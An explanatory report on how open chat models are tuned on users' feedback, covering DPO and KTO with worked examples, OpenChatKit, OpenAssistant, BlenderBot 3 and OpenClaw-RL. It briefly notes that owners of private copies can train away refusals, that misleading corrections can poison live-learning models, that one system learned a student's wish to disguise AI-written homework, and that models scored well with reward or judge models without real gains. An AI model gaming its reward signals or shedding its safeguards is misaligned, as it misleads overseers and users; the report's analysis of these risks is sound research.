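# Openly released chat models tuned on public feedback: what happens and what it means for safety

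## What is an openly released chat model, and how can its users change it?

A chat model is a language model trained to answer people in conversation. An openly released chat model is one whose developer has published its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. Most well-known chat models run only on company servers, but anyone with suitable hardware can download an openly released model's weights, run the model without asking the developer, and train it further. Some developers also host a copy for the public, record how people react to its replies, and train the next version on those records.

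Every chat model begins as a base model, which only continues text. Developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) to predict the next token, which doesn't require it to answer questions. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). The base model GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old by explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though the request were a line on a random web page. InstructGPT, the chat-style model that OpenAI made from GPT-3, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

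*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned a base model, GPT-3, into a chat model. Contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is called instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning. Contractors then ranked alternative replies to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) to adjust the chat model so that its replies scored higher on the reward model. The contractors preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. The tuning used less than 2% of the computing and data that went into the base model, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*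 (2022). Someone without the money to build a base model can therefore still afford to change how one behaves.

The public already had a limited part in InstructGPT. Most of the prompts came from customers using OpenAI's web interface, where a recurring notice warned them that their data could be used to train later models. Contractors then judged the model's answers. When a model is tuned on public feedback, its users both write the prompts and judge the answers.

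### What a release contains

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Three kinds of release matter most here.

In an API-only release, the developer publishes an interface that takes in text and returns text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one that hides how it produces output from input, a process that may involve several models and filters. Some companies let customers tune a model through the interface, but the customers never receive the weights.

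Under the same paper's definition, an open-weight release includes the complete weights, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the probability of any continuation of a text. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. The training data usually stay private.

A fully open release adds the data and the code. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with the training text, the examples and comparisons for the later stages, the training code, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Apertus 1.5, a more recent Swiss public project, also publishes the charter that guides the model's behaviour, because it counts "open values" as part of openness (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*).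 *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes models, depends on such releases because it follows Olmo and Apertus models from one training stage to the next.

The phrase "open source" blurs these differences. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that a model can meet the Open Source Initiative's formal definition if its developers release "sufficiently detailed data information", even without the complete training data.

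None of this shows whether the public's reactions shape a model. The Apertus team published its preference data, but a judge model supplied the scores behind it. Some of the most active feedback loops run inside closed products.

### The kinds of feedback

Explicit feedback is what a user gives on purpose, usually by pressing something:

- A thumb: the user clicks thumbs-down under a reply with a wrong date.
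- A flag: the user reports a reply as abusive.
- A comparison: the user sees two replies side by side and picks the clearer one.
- A model answer: the user types what the reply should have been, an option that Together's *Announcing OpenChatKit* (2023) offered alongside thumbs and flags.

Most people press nothing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that asking for ratings can also disrupt a conversation, and look instead for implicit feedback in chat logs. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort such reactions into five types, to which products add a sixth, drawn from what users do:

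- A repeated or rephrased request: "I meant the river Amazon, not the company."
- A complaint with a correction: "No, the function should return a list."
- A complaint without one: "That's wrong."
- A request for clarification: "What do you mean by 'amortise'?"
- Praise: "Perfect, thanks."
- Behaviour: a programmer keeps a suggested line of code, or deletes it.

### The feedback loop

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a working feedback loop in a closed product. It describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from Llama 3.1, its own open-weight model, and built fifteen versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch.

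Meta began each cycle by serving a version of the model to users. It logged millions of conversations, along with signals such as emoji reactions, written comments and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

Filters then removed conversations that failed privacy or safety checks, and a clustering step removed near-duplicates. No single character could account for more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% had to be opening turns. Annotators ranked pairs of replies and rewrote poor ones.

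Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to screen out feedback that is valid but reflects only one user's preferences. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it should be vegan. The complaint is fair, but a model that learned from it would give vegan recipes to everyone who asked for pasta. When the researchers had another model select the complaints that should apply to every user asking the same question, it kept only 47.9%.

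After curation, Meta trained a new version and tested it offline first, using standard benchmarks, side-by-side human comparisons and safety checks. Versions that passed went into a seven-day A/B test, which typically sent a tenth of the traffic to the new model and a tenth to the old one. Meta released the winner to users and repeated the cycle. Seven of the eight versions tested after launch raised engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much, though people can use a product more without being better served by it.

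Meta took about a month to produce each version. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports producing a new checkpoint every five hours. At that pace, software has to do nearly all of the curating. According to the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS, Cursor's rewards depend partly on whether the user kept a suggested edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up.

### Three ways of training on feedback

The simplest method is imitation, in which the developer collects replies that users liked and trains the model to reproduce them, as in instruction tuning. Meta used a refinement called rejection sampling. For each logged prompt, a model wrote several candidate replies, a reward model scored them, and the best one entered the training set if its score cleared a threshold. Imitation makes poor use of complaints, because replies with a thumbs-down are left out of the data and the model doesn't learn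 to avoid them.

A reward model scores replies and can learn from both the preferred and the rejected reply in a comparison. It usually assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to give high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

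The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on replies like those it has seen. Meta's twelfth version moved too far from such replies. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%.

The third approach, preference optimisation, does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal of high reward with limited drift. The model that best meets this goal has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Run backwards, the formula gives the reward of a reply in terms of how much its probability has changed, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.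 That term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. What remains is the DPO loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the reply the user preferred (the winner) and y_l is the other reply (the loser). The model in training, with weights θ, gives a reply y the probability π_θ(y | x). The reference model, a frozen copy from before the training, gives it the probability π_ref(y | x). The change in the reply's log-probability since training began is r_θ(x,y) = log[π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], where log is the natural logarithm. The constant β sets how strongly the loss discourages drift from the reference model. Training averages the loss over all the pairs.

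As a toy example of one update, suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 40% and B 60%, and a user prefers A. Before any training the model equals its reference, so r_θ is zero for both replies and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Take β = 0.1 and a step size of 10, which is far larger than in real training. The update adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 to the log-odds of A, where the factor of 0.5 is σ(0). The log-odds rise from −0.405 to 0.095, which raises the probability of A to 52%. The loss falls to 0.668, and the next update from the same pair is slightly smaller because the model has already moved a little toward the user's preference.

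DPO needs pairs, and a thumb comes alone. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a loss for single verdicts, borrowing from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory the idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y - v(x,y)$$

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{for a thumbs-up} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{for a thumbs-down} \end{cases}$$

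The symbols x, y, σ, β and r_θ mean the same as before, and v is the value of the reply to the user. The reference point z₀ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which measures their overall drift. The software estimates it from each small batch of examples. λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable replies, both 1 by default, and λ_y is whichever of them applies. As with DPO, training averages the loss over the data.

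In the toy case, a thumbs-up on A alone gives a starting loss of 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. The update adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 to the log-odds, where 0.25 is the slope of σ at zero and 0.6 is the probability that A does not yet have. This raises A's probability from 40% to 44%. A thumbs-down on B instead would raise it to 42%, but only because A is the only other reply and so gains all the probability that B loses. In a real model, that probability could go to any other reply, including a worse one.

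The weights matter because users rarely give equal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. When there is one liked reply for every ten disliked ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D between 10 and 15 and leaving λ_U at 1. In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and on one Llama model it still did so after they discarded up to 90% of the liked examples. But they made most of these ratings by splitting up pairs from research datasets, so the result is only indirect evidence about clicks from a live product. KTO also barely reacts to ratings that clash strongly with what the model has already learned, which protects it from mis-clicks but risks ignoring a user who is right about something difficult.

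### Hosted copies and private copies

All of these methods need a record of the prompt, the reply and the reaction. The developer normally gets this record only if somebody hosts the model and logs its use. A copy on a private machine sends the developer nothing, which Bengio and colleagues count among the benefits of open weights because users can keep sensitive data off other people's servers. Even software built around users' choices may not report them. The open-source coding assistant Continue did not report whether programmers accepted its suggestions until RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* modified it. The modified version records a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if ten seconds pass or the programmer edits something else.

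The owner of a private copy can still train it, because they have weights to change and the original download to use as the reference model. The feedback can be the owner's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, clicks from a firm's customers, or made-up labels. The loss is calculated the same way for all of them. If the winner and loser in the toy DPO example are swapped, the same arithmetic lowers A from 40% to 29%. An owner can just as easily reward the model for answering requests that the developer had trained it to refuse.

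Public feedback can change a released model in two settings. In a central project, one organisation hosts the model, gathers reactions, decides which to use and publishes the next version. A foolish or hostile rating has to get past the organisation's curation before it can alter the published weights. Independent derivatives are models that other people make from the published weights, using whatever feedback they like. The maker of a derivative may be the only person who rates its replies and the only one who decides which ratings count. A derivative can also have its own users whose feedback helps improve it. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor built its coding model on open weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot can learn from the reactions of Cursor's users only if Cursor shares them.

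## How have open projects collected and used public feedback?

In March 2023, Together, a company that provides computing for AI, set out to run OpenChatKit, an open project that would collect feedback centrally. Its partners were LAION, a largely volunteer group that publishes datasets, and the AI company Ontocord. Meta had already put a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, online, partly to collect the public's reactions. OpenChatKit also let members of the public contribute whole datasets to the next round of training.

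### OpenChatKit

Together made the 20-billion-parameter chat model by tuning GPT-NeoX, a base model from the open research group EleutherAI, on 43 million instructions. Nguyen, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *THE OIG DATASET*, describe the collection as almost purely synthetic, meaning that software had turned existing text into requests and replies. About three-quarters of the instructions came from academic datasets, where answers may be short and the tasks artificial. The researchers hypothesized that training on many average examples, followed by a small set of good ones, would produce a capable chatbot without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

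Together listed the model's known faults at launch and asked the public to help fix them. The model made up facts, wrote poor code, sometimes repeated itself, lost track when the user changed the subject and couldn't produce a long essay or story. Users could report such faults, and Together promised to review the reports periodically and turn them into datasets. Programmers could also contribute a dataset by adding a short file with its web address to the project's GitHub page. Together would then download the data, process it and use it in the next training run. One file could bring in thousands of examples, so these contributors had far more influence than users who clicked thumbs up or down.

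A second model, with 6 billion parameters, handled moderation by sorting messages into five classes: "casual", "possibly needs caution", "probably needs caution", "needs caution" and "needs intervention". Together's *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1*, the model's documentation page, lists "I want to call in sick" as casual, "I hate my job and I don't want to go there" as possibly needing caution, and a call to "do something about these people" as needing intervention. By default, the chatbot refused to answer only messages in the last class, so the three middle labels changed nothing. Nguyen and colleagues wanted each operator to decide which kinds of message to block.

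The documentation is inconsistent about what the moderation model checked. The launch post describes a check on the user's question, while the model's own page describes a check on the chatbot's answer as well. A check on questions alone would miss a harmful answer to an innocent question. Together warned that the moderation model would sometimes block harmless messages and allow harmful ones.

Together's *OpenChatKit now runs on consumer GPUs with a new 7B parameter model* (2023) gave the first results on 30 March. In under three weeks, the public demo had handled more than 240,000 requests and collected more than 1,200 feedback submissions, or about one for every 200 requests. The share of people who gave feedback may have been higher, since one person could send many requests. People had also downloaded the model more than 18,000 times for private use, which the demo didn't record.

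The same announcement introduced version 0.16, for which Together tuned two models on the first batch of feedback, the original and a new one with 7 billion parameters. When compressed, the new model needed 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 21 for the larger original. Together also published the feedback as an open dataset, along with a training script, so outsiders could read the public's contributions and repeat the training, which is impossible with a closed product. The announcement doesn't give the number of submissions that passed review or the reviewers' criteria. It emphasizes users' examples of ideal responses, which suggests that the models learned by imitating those examples and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings played little part.

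### Three emails

The feedback included three examples of good emails. Together wrote that after tuning on only these three, the models did "considerably better at writing emails", and published three before-and-after pairs of samples.

One pair shows a clear improvement. The prompt asked for an email inviting friends to dinner on Friday. The old model wrote a vague greeting that never mentioned dinner. The new model wrote an invitation with a day and a time, but it also invented a project to celebrate and told friends who couldn't come to send someone else.

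In another pair, the request was for a reminder to parents about a school bake sale. The old model wrote a short, usable reminder that asked for volunteers. The new one wrote a longer, more formal version.

In the remaining pair, the printed request is "Write a formal letter of resignation", but both replies are letters about salary, not resignations. The heading above the pair is "Email requesting a raise", so Together may have pasted in the wrong request. If so, both models did roughly what the user wanted, and the later letter is just fuller. If the printed request is correct, the model failed both before and after the feedback, and its later reply was longer.

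All three later emails contain the phrase "I am writing to you today" and end with a placeholder for the sender's name. None of the earlier emails has either feature. We would expect this if the models had learned a template. Three examples could plausibly teach a layout that already appeared many times in the base model's training text, but they are much less likely to teach a model to work out what the user is asking for.

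Even the narrower claim needs better evidence than this. Together chose the samples, and a chat model can answer the same request well on one try and badly on the next. The models were also trained on the rest of the feedback, so the three emails may not have caused the change. A fair test would tune one copy with the three emails and another without them, have both answer a few hundred email requests, and show the replies to judges who don't know which copy wrote them.

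Users contributed little to OpenChatKit's later additions. Together's *OpenChatKit* (2023), the guide to the project's code, explains how to tune a Llama 2 model on ready-made datasets of questions and book summaries. As of October 2024, nobody had changed the code since April.

### OpenAssistant

At the same time, LAION was also running OpenAssistant, in which volunteers wrote conversations to train a chatbot instead of reacting to a finished one. They played both the user and the assistant. LAION's *Open-Assistant* (2022) set out a plan copied from InstructGPT, with the public in place of the paid contractors. The plan already accounted for "unreliable potentially malicious users" and called for several independent votes on every ranking.

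Volunteers on the OpenAssistant website could write an opening request, answer someone else's request, continue a conversation as the user, label a message or rank competing answers. Several people could reply to the same message, so a conversation could branch into a tree. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Of the 66,497 trees, only 10,968 were complete, and 52,159 consisted of a single opening request. Writing opening requests was quick and so popular that the project held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. Writing a good answer often required research, and the project gave extra points for it.

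Volunteers often disagreed about which answer was best, so the project merged their rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule. The rule compares the answers two at a time and accepts the most decisive majorities first, skipping any result that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose seven volunteers prefer answer A to B by five votes to two, B to C by five to two, and C to A by four to three. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule accepts the first two, drops C's narrow win over A, and ranks the answers A, B, C.

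Volunteers also did most of the policing:

- The website automatically removed messages that several users had marked as spam.
- An author earned many of the points for an answer only later, if other users ranked it highly, and could lose points if they voted it down.
- A "Trollboard", visible to moderators, listed the users with the most reports, negative labels and down-votes.
- Moderators could delete one message or everything a user had written.

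To check the moderation, Köpf and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over about 75,000 messages. Deleted messages had an average toxicity score of 4.6%, against 1.0% for those that stayed, so the moderators were evidently tending to remove the more toxic messages. The 4.6% average is still low because they also deleted many messages for other reasons, perhaps factual or grammatical errors, and a toxicity filter alone would have let those through.

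The volunteers were not representative of the public. In a survey, 89.1% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26. The survey is limited evidence, because the project announced it on its Discord server and got only 270 answers, equal to about 2% of the volunteers and probably from the more active ones. A small number of enthusiasts also wrote a large share of the messages. Most messages were in English or Spanish, and Spanish was common because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project. A model tuned on this data learns what a group of mostly young, technically minded men consider a good answer, and the most prolific contributors have the most influence on it.

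Köpf and colleagues tuned several open-weight models on the conversations and concluded that the results consistently beat the base models. "Consistently" is a slight overstatement. On a set of standard language tests, the 40-billion-parameter Falcon model rose from 72.3 to 74.0, but the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model slipped from 60.33 to 60.28. When another language model compared replies, a Falcon model tuned on only the top-ranked conversations scored 1192 to ChatGPT's 1110, but on a programming test it scored 9% to ChatGPT's 72%. The volunteers had taught it to write replies that the judging model rated highly without teaching it to program well.

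Adding a reward model and reinforcement learning helped OpenAssistant less than it had helped InstructGPT. It raised the comparison score of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 979 to 1068 but lowered its programming score from 20% to 15%. Köpf and colleagues suspected that their data was the cause. OpenAssistant's volunteers had mostly ranked replies written by each other, whereas OpenAI's contractors had ranked replies written by the model. OpenAssistant's reward model was therefore trained on few examples of the mistakes that a chat model makes.

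The project lasted less than a year. Its founder, Yannic Kilcher, announced the end in a video, which Willison (2023) summarises in *4th November 2023*, an entry on his blog. The organisers counted the project as a success because other teams were already training on the dataset, but they could no longer justify the effort of running the servers and the moderation teams. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)* contains the 208,584 messages and 13,854 finished trees that volunteers had produced by 5 November 2023. A separate file contains 19,296 messages that failed review or that moderators deleted, so outsiders can study the rejected material too.

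### Learning from ordinary conversations

OpenAssistant needed people to visit a special website and complete tasks there. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) asks less of contributors. It presents the ShareLM plugin, a browser add-on that lets people donate the conversations they already have on most chat platforms to an open dataset. They can rate single replies or whole conversations, and delete anything private before it leaves their computer. Donors still have to install the add-on, though, and ratings still depend on people choosing to give them.

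More recent methods skip the rating and learn from whatever the user types next. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classed 26.5% as new attempts at the same request with some feedback in them, and only 1.25% as praise, since satisfied users tend to leave. The first category is generous, so 26.5% is a smaller improvement on OpenChatKit's 0.5% than it looks. One of the paper's examples is a user who asks about the cultural meaning of hoods in a fictional world and then asks how different social classes there see them, which most people would call a follow-up question.

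Jin and colleagues turned these messages into training data in two ways. In the first, they gave the model its earlier reply and the user's follow-up and told it to write a better reply. They then paired the two replies, marking the new one as preferred and the old one as rejected. In the second, which also works when the user never complains, the model wrote 64 replies to a request, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies formed the pair.

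Both methods also use a persona, which is a summary in up to five points of how a user likes to be answered. A language model writes it from that user's past messages. The reward model takes the persona as input when scoring replies. For training, the researchers changed the DPO loss only by adding the persona p to the prompt, so that π(y | x) became π(y | x, p). The same reply can then be preferred for a user who likes statistics and rejected for one who doesn't.

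The researchers tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. To avoid training on ChatGPT's words, they kept the real users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones written by Llama. Some of the feedback therefore refers to faults in the discarded replies. For example, one user's complaint, "i said 2000 + word", was about ChatGPT's essay, and Llama's replacement may have been long enough.

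In the main test, OpenAI's o3 model read conversations from 100 users and judged whether each user would prefer the new reply or ChatGPT's original. Llama's replies won 32.5% of the time before tuning and 52.0% after training on the guided rewrites. Jin and colleagues also trained a version on replies that Llama had rewritten without seeing its first attempt or the user's reaction, and it won 46.3% of the time. So about 14 points of the 19.5-point gain came without the users' comments. The comments made almost no difference on AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions, where the model scored 35.2% with them and 34.7% without.

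Ten people judged 50 exchanges each and preferred the tuned models to the original Llama 73% to 74% of the time. But they were guessing what other people would have liked, not rating answers to their own questions.

The researchers found no public collection of real users working through hard problems, so they simulated user feedback. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, in which human annotators had marked the errors, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on solutions rewritten in response to these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, even though the comments never included the right answer. The result is encouraging, but the simulated comments were based on known errors, and a real student may object to a correct step.

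Much of the improvement came from filtering. Jin and colleagues' model gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test when they trained it on every guided rewrite, but 23.4 when they used a reward model to discard poor examples. They also found that data from 1,268 users worked better than the same amount from ten. All of these experiments used a fixed set of old conversations, and the researchers never gave the tuned model back to the people whose messages had trained it.

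### Training while the user works

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a language model while people are using it. It works with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on the user's own computer. The assistant's model runs on a training server, which answers requests and, in the background, adjusts the model after every 16 usable exchanges. A user may therefore start one task with one version of the model and finish the next task with another.

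A judge model reads each reply together with the user's next message and extracts up to two signals. One is a score of +1, 0 or −1. "That worked" gets +1, and a repeated request usually gets −1. The score applies to the whole reply, so a −1 makes every word in it somewhat less likely, including the good parts.

The other signal is a hint, which the judge writes only if the message contains a usable correction. If the user says "you should have checked the file first", the hint tells the model to check the file. The server adds the hint to the original prompt and measures how it changes the model's probability for each possible next token:

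$$A(v) = w(v)\,\operatorname{clip}\big(\log \pi(v \mid s, h) - \log \pi(v \mid s),\; -C,\; C\big)$$

Here v is a token, s is the text so far, h is the hint and π is the model's probability. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The clip function limits the difference to the range −C to C, so that one strange hint can't badly damage the model. Wang and colleagues set C to 1 for personal assistants. The weight w(v) is the token's probability divided by the total probability of the four most likely tokens.

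Suppose the hint is to avoid bold text, and at some point in a reply the model's probability of starting a bold phrase is 40% without the hint and 10% with it. The difference in logarithms is −1.39, which clip limits to −1. If the four most likely tokens have a combined probability of 80%, w is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and A is −0.5. The update makes bold text less likely at that point, while the rest of the reply is updated using the values of A calculated there. After enough such updates, the model should avoid bold text even without the hint.

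The tests used simulated users instead of members of the public. The language model Qwen3-32B played three users working on school mathematics: a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The assistant ran on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The first message of each session did not mention the user's preference. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions the assistant needed to satisfy the preference on its first attempt three times in a row.

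When the three simulated users shared one model, training on both scores and hints took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for scores alone and 29.7 for hints alone. Mem0, a tool that stores notes about a user and adds them to the prompt, took 14.5. When each user had a separate model, training took about as long as Mem0, at 15.0 sessions against 15.1. For the student, Mem0 was faster, at 13.4 sessions against 19.2 for training. An assistant with 32 billion parameters learned no faster than the small one.

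These tests measured style, and none required the mathematics to be right. The student's test checked for the absence of features like bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant's for a length of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher's for warm phrases such as "well done!". Satisfying the student's preference also amounts to helping hide the use of AI, and the system learned this preference as readily as the others.

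Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that learns this way, and that its weights may store private information about its users. A notes tool can also store private information, but its user can open the notes and delete it.

The table sets out who supplied and checked the feedback in each case, and where the results went.

| Project | Who gives the feedback | Who checks it | What is published | Who receives the updated model |
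|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChatKit | Users of a public demo; contributors of datasets | Together | Weights, code, training data and the first batch of feedback | Anyone who downloads the new version |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers who write, label and rank messages | Other volunteers and human moderators | Weights, code and conversations, including rejected messages | Anyone who downloads it; users of the project's chat site while it ran |
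| ShareLM | People who donate their own chats | Donors, who can delete chats before sharing them | Plugin, code and conversations | Nobody directly: the project supplies data for others to train on |
| RL from Human Interaction | WildChat users, through their follow-up messages; simulated users for mathematics | Filtering rules and a reward model | Method and results | Nobody in the study: the people who wrote the messages never used the tuned model |
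| OpenClaw-RL | Simulated users in the tests; the assistant's own users in practice | A judge model | Method, results and code | Everyone who shares the training server, within a few sessions |

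## How reliable is the public's feedback, and does training on it help?

Meta's work on BlenderBot 3 produced the most complete public record of a chat model learning from its users. Meta put the chatbot online in August 2022 and trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on users' conversations with the original. It then published those conversations with the users' ratings and paid workers' judgements, so outsiders can check the feedback and how it affected the model.

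### The chatbot and its visitors

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and store notes about the person it was talking to. Meta built it from its own base model, OPT-175B. Anyone could download versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, but Meta limited the full-size weights to academics, industrial research labs, and people working in government or civil society.

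Adults in the United States could talk to the chatbot on a public website and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under any reply. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. People could untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. Meta trained the model on the data in large batches, so it did not change while people were using it.

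Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, released more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Their analysis covers the 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. In that period, 31% of users gave a thumbs up or down at least once, but only about 4.5% of the chatbot's replies received one, split almost evenly between likes (2.26%) and dislikes (2.20%). Meta collected feedback through its buttons about nine times as often as OpenChatKit did.

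Many visitors were trying to provoke the chatbot. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages as unsafe. By that rule, about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations, which made up 26% of all conversations. The researchers describe the cut-off as fairly arbitrary. Lowering it to 2% raises the adversarial share of conversations to 42%, and lowering it to 1% raises the share to 47%.

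Publicity also increased the share of adversarial conversations, which was far lower before the launch, when visitors came from a small advertising campaign. After the launch and the news coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, Meta and its chief executive. A less famous company's chatbot might attract a much smaller share of hostile users.

### How often paid workers agreed with users

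To judge the feedback, Meta showed samples of the messages to crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online. Three of them looked at each message, and the majority decided whether it was good. They approved of 83.1% of the chatbot's replies but only 66.3% of the messages people wrote to it. In adversarial conversations, they approved of only 45.5% of people's messages.

The crowdworkers also judged replies that users had already rated:

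| What the user did | Replies that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---|
| Liked the reply | 89.7% |
| Gave no feedback | 82.5% |
| Flagged it as off topic | 38.4% |
| Flagged it as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Flagged it as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked it for another reason | 70.5% |

Crowdworkers rated about 51% of the disliked replies as bad and 49% as good, if we weight users' reasons for disliking replies by how often they chose them. A dislike is still informative, because crowdworkers rated only 17.5% of the replies without feedback as bad. A like is less informative, since they still rated 10.3% of the liked replies as bad.

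These numbers measure disagreement, and the crowdworkers weren't necessarily right, since they were strangers reading the conversation afterwards and the user knew what they had wanted from it. The agreement rates also depend heavily on the voting rule. In an earlier test of the 3-billion-parameter version, Shuster and colleagues counted a reply as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it. Under that rule, crowdworkers agreed with 79% of users' dislikes and 70% of their likes. Under the majority rule, they agreed with about 51% of dislikes and 90% of likes. The two samples came from different periods, but the change of rule probably explains much of the reversal.

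People who insult a chatbot may still rate it honestly, so a project that discards all their feedback loses some useful ratings. Crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the replies that users liked in adversarial conversations, compared with 91.7% in other conversations. But they agreed slightly more often with adversarial users' complaints that a reply was off topic or nonsensical than with other users'. Xu and colleagues published both the full data and a version without conversations where the user ever triggered a safety classifier, so others can choose which to use.

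### Training a model to predict the ratings

Since more than 95% of replies had no rating, Xu and colleagues trained reward models to supply the missing ones. These were simple classifiers that labelled a single reply as good or bad. The researchers tested them on messages where all three crowdworkers had agreed:

- A reward model trained on users' thumbs was right 80.7% of the time.
- Accuracy rose to 82.0% when the researchers removed users whose ratings often clashed with the model's predictions, a simple way to screen out trolls.
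- Training on crowdworkers' labels instead gave 88.8%.
- The crowdworkers' labels and the screened thumbs together gave 89.2%.

The paid labels were also far more efficient. In a separate comparison, training on 1,931 of them produced a more accurate model (82.5%) than training on the roughly 79,000 thumbs in the training set (80.7%). Adding the users' thumbs to all 19,312 paid training labels improved accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

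This test favoured the paid labels, though, because crowdworkers had also decided the correct answers. It shows that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings poorly predict crowdworkers' judgements. A test of which replies the next user will like might have given a different result, but Xu and colleagues don't report one. Requiring all three crowdworkers to agree also removed the difficult cases.

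For the main experiments, Meta used a reward model also trained on existing safety datasets. Its accuracy on good and bad replies was slightly lower, at 87.5%, but it classified 98.2% of messages correctly on a separate safety test.

### How the Cringe loss uses bad replies

Training a model only to make a disliked reply less likely can make an equally bad reply more likely. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by comparing each token of a bad reply with a plausible alternative from the model itself.

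At each position in the bad reply, the software takes the k tokens that the model considers most likely, leaving out the one that actually appeared. It draws one of these at random, with likelier tokens having a better chance. The loss for that position is

$$L_{\text{Cringe}} = \log\big(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big)$$

Here s⁻ and s⁺ are the model's raw scores, before conversion to probabilities, for the token in the bad reply and for its alternative. Good replies get the ordinary imitation loss. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the loss on bad replies, which is weighted by a constant α.

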